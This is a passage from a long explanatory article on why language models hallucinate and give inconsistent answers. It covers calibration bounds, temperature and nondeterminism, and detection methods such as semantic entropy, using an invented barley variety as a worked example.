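| 1,625,000 | 0.095 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.16 − δ |

With 100,000 examples, the corrections add up to 0.35, which is more than the singleton rate, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. A model trained on so few examples could still make many mistakes. The middle row treats each record in Variety Finder as one training example, and the bound there is barely above zero. With 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 16 per cent of the time.

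The theorem also limits how high the error rate needs to be. In the last case, an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 0.199, so the best calibrated model would be wrong on about 16 to 20 per cent of questions.

That percentage covers all questions, weighted by how often each comes up, including questions about famous barleys that the model has read about many times. We can infer little from it about any one variety. For a barley that never appeared in the training text, a random pick from the 80 possible years is wrong 79 times in 80.

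More text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate, because a bigger collection also adds new obscure subjects. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few subjects are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often stays roughly constant as a collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training. If three websites carry the same trial report and two copies are deleted, its facts may become singletons.

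### Experiments that varied the share of rare facts

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. A "monofact" is a fact that appears once, so the monofact rate is much the same as the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns varied how unevenly the records repeated, trained a model on each version, and used each model to generate 10,000 records. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

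A false-record rate of half the monofact rate is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which was also rising. But it does mean that the monofact rate alone poorly predicts the error rate. When Miao and Kearns tried to work out exact coefficients, the values varied with the type of model and the data. Their results support the direction of the relationship much better than its size.

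They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts learned faster and hallucinated less.

Miao and Kearns also tested the role of calibration by deliberately making the models less calibrated, which they did by repeating a small part of the training data many times. At a monofact rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by about 40 per cent. This fits the theory, in which greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum error rate. In the bigram models, repeating about 6 per cent of the records halved the false output in some cases.

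In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. For the T5 models, early repetition made almost no difference. Repeating data at both stages helped none of the four models. Most of today's chat models share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to them. The theory gives a minimum error rate but doesn't cover when in training the repetition should happen, so it can't explain the difference between the GPT-2 and T5 models.

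Another reason for caution about the 40 per cent drop is that Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in text that the models wrote freely. They explain the drop as a shift of probability towards facts the model had learned with confidence. In effect, the model writes about things it has learned better, but a user who asks who bred an obscure barley has already chosen the subject. When the prompt fixed the subject, as in "[Name]'s birthday is", T5-Small's accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition, while the same model without the repetition kept slowly improving.

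The version of the paper published in February 2026 lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". These are evidently Kalai and Vempala, so the experiments are a less independent check on the theorem than they may seem.

In a later test, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials and changes to DNA sequences, using training sets with different monofact rates. They counted a correct answer as a discovery if it came from a test set newer than all of the model's training data. Higher monofact rates led to more discoveries in both model families tested, and differences in the variety of the training data couldn't explain the effect. The link weakened when repeated training made calibration worse.

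This experiment supports the step that the hallucination bound depends on, which is that a model puts more probability on statements it has never seen when more of the facts in its training data appear only once. It doesn't test the bound directly, because it measured new statements that were true rather than false.

### Where the assumptions fit crop varieties, and where they don't

Assuming error-free training text doesn't weaken the argument, because the theorem gives a minimum error rate, and false training text should raise the rate.

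The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more. In the 2024 proof, every statement the model hasn't read is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues object that this rules out discovery, since it leaves almost no probability for unread statements that are true. They add a "frontier" of statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each frontier statement has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery.

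Some details about crop varieties are also easier to infer than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 barleys, general knowledge made the sowing season easy to guess, but it was little help with the year of release and almost none with the parents. The arbitrary-facts theorem therefore fits parentage well, release years fairly well and sowing season badly. Even parentage isn't completely arbitrary, since a breeder may release two sister varieties from the same cross, and a model trained on text about one could infer the parents of the other.

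Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out another simplification in the 2024 framework: it has no independent notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could contain it, and as a hallucination if not. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it gave a correct barley pedigree that isn't in Wikipedia.

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are the hardest for the theory to explain. Authors, universities and indexes all list a published article, so few articles should appear only once in the training text, and the theorem doesn't explain why a model would make them up. Kalai and Vempala raised this problem themselves in 2024 and suggested that models might lack the capacity to store so many titles. The *Nature* version attributes the invented references to poor models, since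 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

This is consistent with the theorem, because a model can still make errors when its minimum error rate is zero. But it shows that missing facts are only one of several causes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 provide further evidence, since they had stored nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark but still failed to recall many of the rare ones. The theorem may therefore do little to explain why a model names the wrong breeder for a barley variety that a dozen web pages describe.

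### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a claim only about calibrated models, not all language models. Kalai and Vempala warn in the introduction that the result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those covered, such as 3 + 8 or the chemical symbol for gold, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

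In its web article on the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. In a talk on the same research, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In a heading, the 2025 paper calls hallucinations inevitable "only for base models", but even this is slightly too strong, since the proof covers only well-calibrated base models whose training text is missing some facts.

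Other theoretical results sound more pessimistic. Das and Srivastava mention work by Wu and colleagues (2025), who show that hallucination is inevitable in their own framework without assuming calibration. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Suzuki and colleagues (2025) approach the question through computability, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all. A computability argument can show that every model must fail on some question, but the failures could be on questions that nobody asks. For someone who wants to know about a barley variety, how often a model fails matters far more than whether it ever fails.

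A third line of work examines the trade-off between avoiding errors and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a learner that sees only valid examples of an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. They proved that it can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. But according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of this work and a later paper by Kalavasis and colleagues, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output.

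Das and Srivastava make a similar point within Kalai and Vempala's framework, showing that a model cannot avoid hallucinating simply by giving up calibration. The barley model that always gives the same wrong year, for example, is badly calibrated and never right. Hallucination depends instead on whether the model produces statements that were not in its training data, a property they call innovation. If the training text is all true, every hallucination is an innovation. They also prove that a model which innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate.

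One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, the one that needs the fewest assumptions, weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't weaken this way, so more data alone can't eliminate hallucination if the model still produces statements it hasn't read. But their proof assumes that all unread statements are equally likely to be true, so Uzunoglu and colleagues' objection also applies to it.

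These results contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The database with a calculator avoids hallucination because it gives only stored answers and the results of sums, which follow a rule, and declines everything else. It would be a very limited assistant, because people ask assistants to write new sentences and draw new conclusions, any of which can be wrong. The remaining dispute is about how much a system must give up to avoid false answers, which depends on the kind of question. An assistant gives up very little by declining to state the release year of a barley absent from its training text, since for every 80 such questions it loses one correct guess and avoids 79 wrong ones.

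## Why do repeated answers to the same question contradict one another?

Each time a model gets the same question about a barley's release year, it assigns almost exactly the same probabilities to the possible years. Only the random draw from those probabilities changes, so the answers differ more often when the probabilities are spread more widely.

### How often two answers agree

For each token in its vocabulary, a model first computes a raw score called a logit. The software then turns the logits into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax, which appears in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on hallucinations in industrial settings, in this form:

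$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. A small T widens the gaps between logits, so the leading token gets more of the probability. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose an assistant at temperature 1 puts 15 per cent on 1987 as Aldmoor's year of release, 15 per cent on 1996, 10 per cent on 2004 and 5 per cent on each of twelve other years. Two fresh conversations are separate draws, so the chance that both produce 1987 is 0.15 × 0.15. Adding up the same product for every year gives the chance that the two answers agree:

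$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 2(0.15)^2 + (0.10)^2 + 12(0.05)^2 = 0.085$$

Two answers would therefore give different years more than nine times in ten, and three answers would all differ about 76 per cent of the time. A model with a spread like this could easily give three different birthdays, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai and colleagues.

The same sum works for the other details, again with invented probabilities.

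| Detail | How the probability is spread | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Aldmoor's year of release | Two years at 0.15, one at 0.10, twelve at 0.05 | 8.5% |
| Aldmoor's breeder | Four breeders at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 30% |
| Aldmoor's parentage | Fifty equally likely crosses | 2% |
| A famous barley's year of release | 0.97 on one year | 94% |

If Aldmoor's three details are independent, the probability that two profiles match on all of them is 0.085 × 0.30 × 0.02, or about once in 2,000 tries. But around 37 per cent of pairs would share at least one detail, most often the breeder. A user who got the same breeder twice might take that as partial confirmation, though it would happen 30 per cent of the time for a barley that doesn't exist.

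### Why each answer makes sense by itself

The probabilities a language model assigns to each token depend on everything written so far, so the details within an answer usually fit together. Once the model has written that a barley was released in 1987, breeders active in the 1980s become more likely and later ones less so. If it drew each detail independently, it would sometimes credit that barley to a company founded in 1995. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls this dependence on earlier tokens "path-dependence" and points out that it allows inconsistent answers to the same question at any temperature above zero.

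Path-dependence also makes full matches between profiles more likely. If the year completely determined the breeder, two profiles with the same year would always share a breeder, and full matches would rise from about one in 2,000 to about one in 590. Each profile would be more internally consistent, but different profiles would still usually contradict each other.

An early guess can also lead to further errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and supported this with the false sum 13 × 745 = 9677. When shown their false claims in new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own as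 wrong and ChatGPT 67 per cent. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference to the errors. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced them sharply, and many current assistants reason first by default, so this problem probably matters less now.

Those questions suited the experiment because the models could check the supporting claims by arithmetic, but nobody can check who bred Aldmoor that way. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, came closer to the barley case by using SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, many of them obscure. They collected 111 answers in which one of three assistants had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent.

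A second test undermines the apparent explanation that the model was trapped by its own first mistake. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as replacing it with the correct one. When Sadi and colleagues asked for each fact separately, the models got only 2 of the 111 right, so they had guessed and then elaborated on the guess rather than overriding a correct answer they could have given. The size of the drop in errors is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had selected answers that contained follow-on claims, and almost any fresh continuation would probably have contained fewer errors.

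In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the effect in longer answers from open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Harder topics could create the same pattern by producing more errors throughout an answer, but the pattern persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The paper's title makes larger models sound worse than they are. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the share of supported claims rose from 37 per cent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75 per cent in the largest.

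Chakrabarti also tracked how uncertain the model was about its next token. Uncertainty jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. For an invented barley variety, this would mean that the probabilities are spread out just before the model gives a year, and that the text then continues as smoothly as it would after a true year.

There is good evidence that the effect is weak for well-known subjects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, then made the first sentence of each false, for instance by altering a birth date, and had the model continue. The share of supported facts fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence and rose slightly across the whole remainder. Accuracy fell from 94.5 per cent in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5 per cent in those of about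 500, but Zhao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the model running out of well-learned facts.

The two sets of results are compatible. A model that gets Harrison Ford's birthday wrong can still recall his films, but a model writing about an obscure barley has little to recall, so its next guess depends mostly on its first. However, no experiment has compared famous and obscure subjects in this way with the same model.

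### What temperature changes

Lowering the temperature makes answers agree more often, but by an amount that depends on the spread. The table below applies the softmax to the barley probabilities, treating each detail as a single token. (A breeder's name usually takes several, so a real model's figures would differ.)

| Temperature | Aldmoor's year | Aldmoor's breeder | Aldmoor's parentage | Famous barley's year |
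|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 39% | 2% | Over 99% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 66% | 2% | Over 99% |

The parentage figure doesn't change because fifty equally likely options stay equally likely at any temperature. A low temperature makes the answers for the year agree far more often, without adding any information about Aldmoor.

Setting the temperature to zero could make answers about a real barley slightly more accurate. If the same spread of years were well calibrated, always choosing a leading year would be right 15 per cent of the time, against 8.5 per cent for sampling. That small gain may not appear in practice. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four open models on 1,094 questions about long-tail knowledge, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. Qwen3.6-35B, for example,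 scored 15.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 16.0 per cent at temperature 1.

Models recall learned facts less accurately at higher temperatures. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) scored ten attempts at each question and found that accuracy fell as the temperature rose in every model tested. Small Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases. Temperature also affects consistency between runs more in some models than in others. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 cut Mistral Large's agreement between runs from 0.91 to 0.61 in one of two tests, while GPT models barely changed.

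### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the random draw but not the model's uncertainty. A model that assigns a probability of 51 per cent to one breeder and 49 per cent to another prints the first name every time, and so does a model that assigns 99 per cent to the first. Anyone who tests only at temperature zero can't distinguish the two models.

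The printed text isn't always identical either. Anthropic warns in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, that "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls" at temperature zero. *GYROval* also describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the total of a long list of numbers can depend slightly on the order in which they are added. Companies that host models process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect that order. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage that Willison quotes, says the changing load on the servers is the main reason nearly all hosted models vary. When the lab used software that kept the calculations the same for every batch size, all 1,000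 texts were identical.

A small rounding difference matters only when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that reads "sugar, flour, and", where a tiny numerical change makes greedy decoding switch from "eggs" to "butter". Everything after that word can then differ too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the small open model Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, its answer diverged at the 58th token from the one it gave alone, while its answers in the other three kinds of batch matched throughout. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

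Hardware and number formats have similar effects. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different greedy outputs from the same model on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of graphics processors could also alter the answer, and that using 32-bit numbers greatly reduced this variation.

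Obscure subjects should be affected most, because they produce more near-ties. A rounding error could not displace a year with a probability of 0.97, but Aldmoor's two leading years are tied at 0.15, so a last-digit difference would be enough to turn 1987 into 1996 and change the rest of the profile. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, supports the general point by attributing the variation left at temperature zero to the few items where a model's leading answers are almost equally likely. None of these tests covered rare facts specifically.

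Some users who ask for temperature zero don't get it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that this happened with an OpenAI reasoning model that doesn't support the setting. A request sent directly to OpenAI returned an error. The same request sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, returned no error, and the model sampled at its default temperature.

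### Wording, language and earlier messages

Changing the question changes the probability of each possible answer. If a user asks about "the Scottish barley Aldmoor", an invented variety, the word "Scottish" makes the model more likely to name a breeder in Fife. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with altered prompts at temperature zero. The share of distinct outputs rose from 24 per cent with exact repeats to 57 per cent with altered prompts for GPT-4o mini, and from 9 to 27 per cent for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every output was different. These figures count any change in the text, including harmless rephrasing, so the share of contradictions must be lower.

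Even the strongest models are somewhat sensitive to wording and repetition on easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple prompts, in groups of four close variants, for *Humanity's First Exam*. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed across repeated runs and every variant in a group, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved understanding images, so the result is weak evidence about memory for facts, but it does show how small error rates add up when every answer must be right.

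Switching language can have the same effect as rewording, as it did in Veselý's plant test, because a model's training text may differ considerably between languages. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) notes that chatbots had given inconsistent answers across languages to questions about that year's European election, and that some answers could have led voters to spoil their ballots.

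Earlier messages in a conversation usually make a model more likely to repeat an answer than contradict it. If "1987" is already in the conversation, the model uses it as part of the text from which it predicts its next answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered difficult science questions after seeing wrong answers earlier in the chat. More than 75 per cent of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. If one of three wrong options was already in the chat, chance would give about a third. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, whether or not it was correct.

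Earlier errors can mislead even larger models and models that recognise the errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that inserting more errors into the record of a long task lowered later accuracy, and that increasing model size didn't eliminate the effect. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried a number puzzle after seeing a failed attempt. Even when they correctly judged that attempt to be wrong, some did much worse than they did without seeing one, while others partly recovered.

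If a user types "are you sure?" under the first Aldmoor profile, the model may repeat 1987 because it has just written it, so the second answer isn't independent of the first. Resampling therefore requires a new conversation.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is a rare attempt to track chatbots over time. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the models were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

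The questions ranged from simple facts to British civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, all far better documented than a minor barley. Repeating the questions daily also can't show why an answer changed. The cause may be a new random draw, an update to the model, or a web page that the chatbot found one day but not the day before.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its fact checks. Some answers changed for an obvious reason, as the chatbots cited the new articles. But xAI's Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor. Full Fact reached ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through developer channels without specifying an exact version, so either company could have changed the version between two rounds of questions. Google objected that the Gemini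 models in the trial were out of date and that Gemini's consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

### Why some inventions repeat

A model can repeat the same invented answer when asked again, even if the question has no right answer. In an example from *LLM literacy series*, a University of New Mexico teaching page, a model asked for an unconventional cat's name gave "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington" nearly every time at low temperature. The names varied widely only at high temperature.

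The same could easily be true of answers about breeders. In the earlier example of 1,000 barleys, a calibrated model would give the largest breeder a 15 per cent probability for any unfamiliar barley, and at temperature 1 its answers would vary a good deal. At temperature zero it would name the largest breeder for every unfamiliar barley, so its answers would be perfectly consistent and right 15 per cent of the time.

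Poor calibration can produce the same consistency at ordinary temperatures. If a model gives the wrong breeder a probability of 0.9, three fresh conversations will all name that breeder 73 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may have repeated its false claim about Soundslice to so many users because it gave that claim a similarly high probability. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) found, with five samples per question, that wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones, but a wrong answer can still be the same every time.

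Researchers have measured confident errors mainly on facts that the models state correctly in other contexts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20 per cent of a Mistral model's hallucinations in one setting passed the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) reports a share of 9 to 43 per cent, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These experiments weren't designed to measure how often a model keeps naming the same invented breeder for a barley it has never encountered.

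## Can agreement between repeated answers show which ones are true?

Disagreement between repeated answers can be a sign that a detail is invented, even when the user doesn't know the correct one. But models repeat some invented details consistently, and checking only for disagreement will miss those.

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, an early detector based on this idea. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it samples several answers to the same prompt and flags sentences on which the answers disagree. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial assistants whose probabilities users can't see.

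### Counting meanings instead of words

Comparing the exact wording of answers works badly, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at OATML published a solution in *Nature* in 2024 called semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times. OATML used ten answers at temperature 1.
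2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group c and ln is the natural logarithm:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers about who bred the invented barley Aldmoor fall into groups of four, three, two and one. The entropy is

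$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28.$$

If all ten answers name the same breeder, the entropy is 0. If they name ten different breeders, it is ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The maximum for five answers is about 1.61, so scores are comparable only when the number of answers is the same. A small sample also understates the entropy when many different answers are likely. Aldmoor's fifty equally likely crosses have a true entropy of 3.91, which ten answers can't reach.

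This version needs only a count of the answers in each group. OATML's main version uses the model's probabilities for each answer instead, but the two performed about equally well.

### How well it picks out wrong answers

OATML tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. Each model also gave one answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it against a reference answer. The researchers then checked whether semantic entropy was higher for the questions the model got wrong.

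They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model to judge its own answer. The share of errors the method catches depends on where the user sets the cut-off and how many false alarms are acceptable, so an AUROC of 0.790 doesn't mean that it catches 79 per cent of them.

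The score of 0.790 covers every kind of wrong answer, including falsehoods the models learned from their training text and repeated each time. The score for confabulations alone should be higher.

A barley profile contains several claims, and one score for the whole profile wouldn't show which are doubtful. OATML faced a similar problem with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. It split the biographies into 150 claims and found that 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. Regenerating each sentence instead would have given misleading scores, because one version might cover a person's family and the next their career.

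Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A stronger alternative, which showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers before asking whether the claim was true, did slightly better than semantic entropy once the researchers had discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims. The test resembles the barley case because the people in it were fairly obscure, but it used only 21 biographies, written by an older model from 2023.

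### How an answer's frequency compares with its accuracy

If an answer's frequency matched its chance of being correct, a breeder named in 60 per cent of a model's answers would be the right one 60 per cent of the time. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested for this match using SimpleQA, the collection of short factual questions that Sadi and colleagues later used. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most frequent answer appeared with how often it was correct.

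In all four models, the answers repeated more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, the share of answers that were correct roughly matched how often the model repeated them. The smaller models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, were less well calibrated than their larger counterparts.

Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching text, so "3 July" and "July 3" could count as two answers, and about a third of SimpleQA's correct answers are dates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. This excluded many questions that these models answer consistently and correctly, so frequent answers are probably more reliable on ordinary questions than on SimpleQA.

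A larger study, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), sampled 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. For instance, among questions where 70 per cent of a base model's answers agreed, about 70 per cent of those majority answers were right. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones, though they answered fewer questions correctly.

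Pretraining should keep agreement close to accuracy for the same reason it keeps δ small, though Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect this to hold for common misconceptions.

Assistants did worse. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident, meaning their majority answers were right less often than the level of agreement implied. Three versions of one Mistral model help to show why. The base version and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. People nearly always use assistants rather than base models, so 90 per cent agreement about a barley's breeder probably means less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that further training can improve calibration by rewarding a model when the spread of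 its repeated answers matches its accuracy.

### Fewer samples, and rules for abstaining

In its blog post, OATML says that about five answers are plenty and that the whole process, including comparing their meanings, takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, matched the original method's detection quality with 59 per cent of the samples. Their method estimates how many different meanings a question is likely to produce, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops when the entropy is clear enough. It also uses the model's probability for each answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, so the method can be useful after one sample. Another approach uses even less computation by predicting semantic entropy from a model's internal activity,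 without any resampling.

A developer can also use agreement to decide when an assistant should decline to answer. In one method tested in *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a model answers once at temperature 0 and then several more times at temperature 1. It returns the first answer if at least half of the others support it, and abstains otherwise. The table uses the barley probabilities from earlier to show how often an answer would pass with five extra samples, under this rule and a stricter one.

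| Rule | Aldmoor's breeder (leading answer at 0.40) | Aldmoor's year (0.15) | Famous barley's year (0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five match | 32% | 3% | Over 99% |
| All five match | 1% | Under 0.1% | 86% |

The majority rule would give users an invented breeder about a third of the time. The strict rule almost never would, but it would also withhold a well-known year about one time in seven.

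Arana and colleagues tested a similar rule on newer models. Their measure, answer instability, is the entropy of five final answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The system abstains when this entropy exceeds a threshold. The measure's AUROC for predicting errors was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4o is very uncertain because that model made few mistakes.

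Instability did about as well as semantic entropy in this experiment, but the two measures were nearly the same calculation because the tasks were arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions, where two answers either match or don't. Instability worked far better on formatting instructions (0.96) than on multiple choice (0.66). None of the tasks involved recalling an obscure fact, so the result is only indirect evidence about barleys. The model tested, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

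### When the same false answer keeps coming back

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that repeated sampling can't reveal, testing nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature zero was wrong and 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same thing.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but more of its remaining errors look like knowledge because the repeated answers agree.

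Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers in four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance (0.5) or worse. It can fall below chance because correct answers occasionally vary and self-consistent errors, by definition, hardly ever do. The low scores are partly due to the test's design, since the researchers selected errors that showed no disagreement. But other detectors also did worse on these errors, including ones that don't rely on repeated answers.

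The temperature of 0.5 probably increased the count. Suppose a model gives one wrong breeder a probability of 0.9 and another breeder 0.1. Fifteen answers would all name the first breeder about 21 per cent of the time at temperature 1, and about 83 per cent of the time at 0.5. Avoiding low temperatures therefore makes a guess easier to expose. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that a very high temperature can create disagreement even about facts the model has learned.

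Rewording the question may not expose a confident error either. *HACK* examined confident errors about facts the models could state correctly in other contexts, and found that these errors were more consistent across different prompts than other hallucinations. For consistent errors, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) recommends checking against outside sources or improving the training data.

### Asking a second model

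Different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent. Checking one model's answer against another's could therefore expose many falsehoods that asking the same model again misses.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how much a second model helps detect errors. They first estimated how well any method could predict errors from the pattern of agreement among one model's answers, by training a neural network on that task. Existing methods were already close to that limit. Adding comparisons with a second model's answers raised the limit, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

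Xue and colleagues also designed a version that saves a lot of computing by consulting the second model only when the first model's answers show a middling level of agreement. If the answers agree strongly, the system accepts them without consulting the second model, so it lets through the self-consistent errors that a second model would be most useful for catching.

Two models can also agree on something false because both learned the same error from the web or both name the largest barley breeder for any unfamiliar variety. Their agreement is better evidence for a detail that is hard to guess, such as an unusual pair of parents, than for the most common breeder or sowing season.

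### Right answers that look like disagreement

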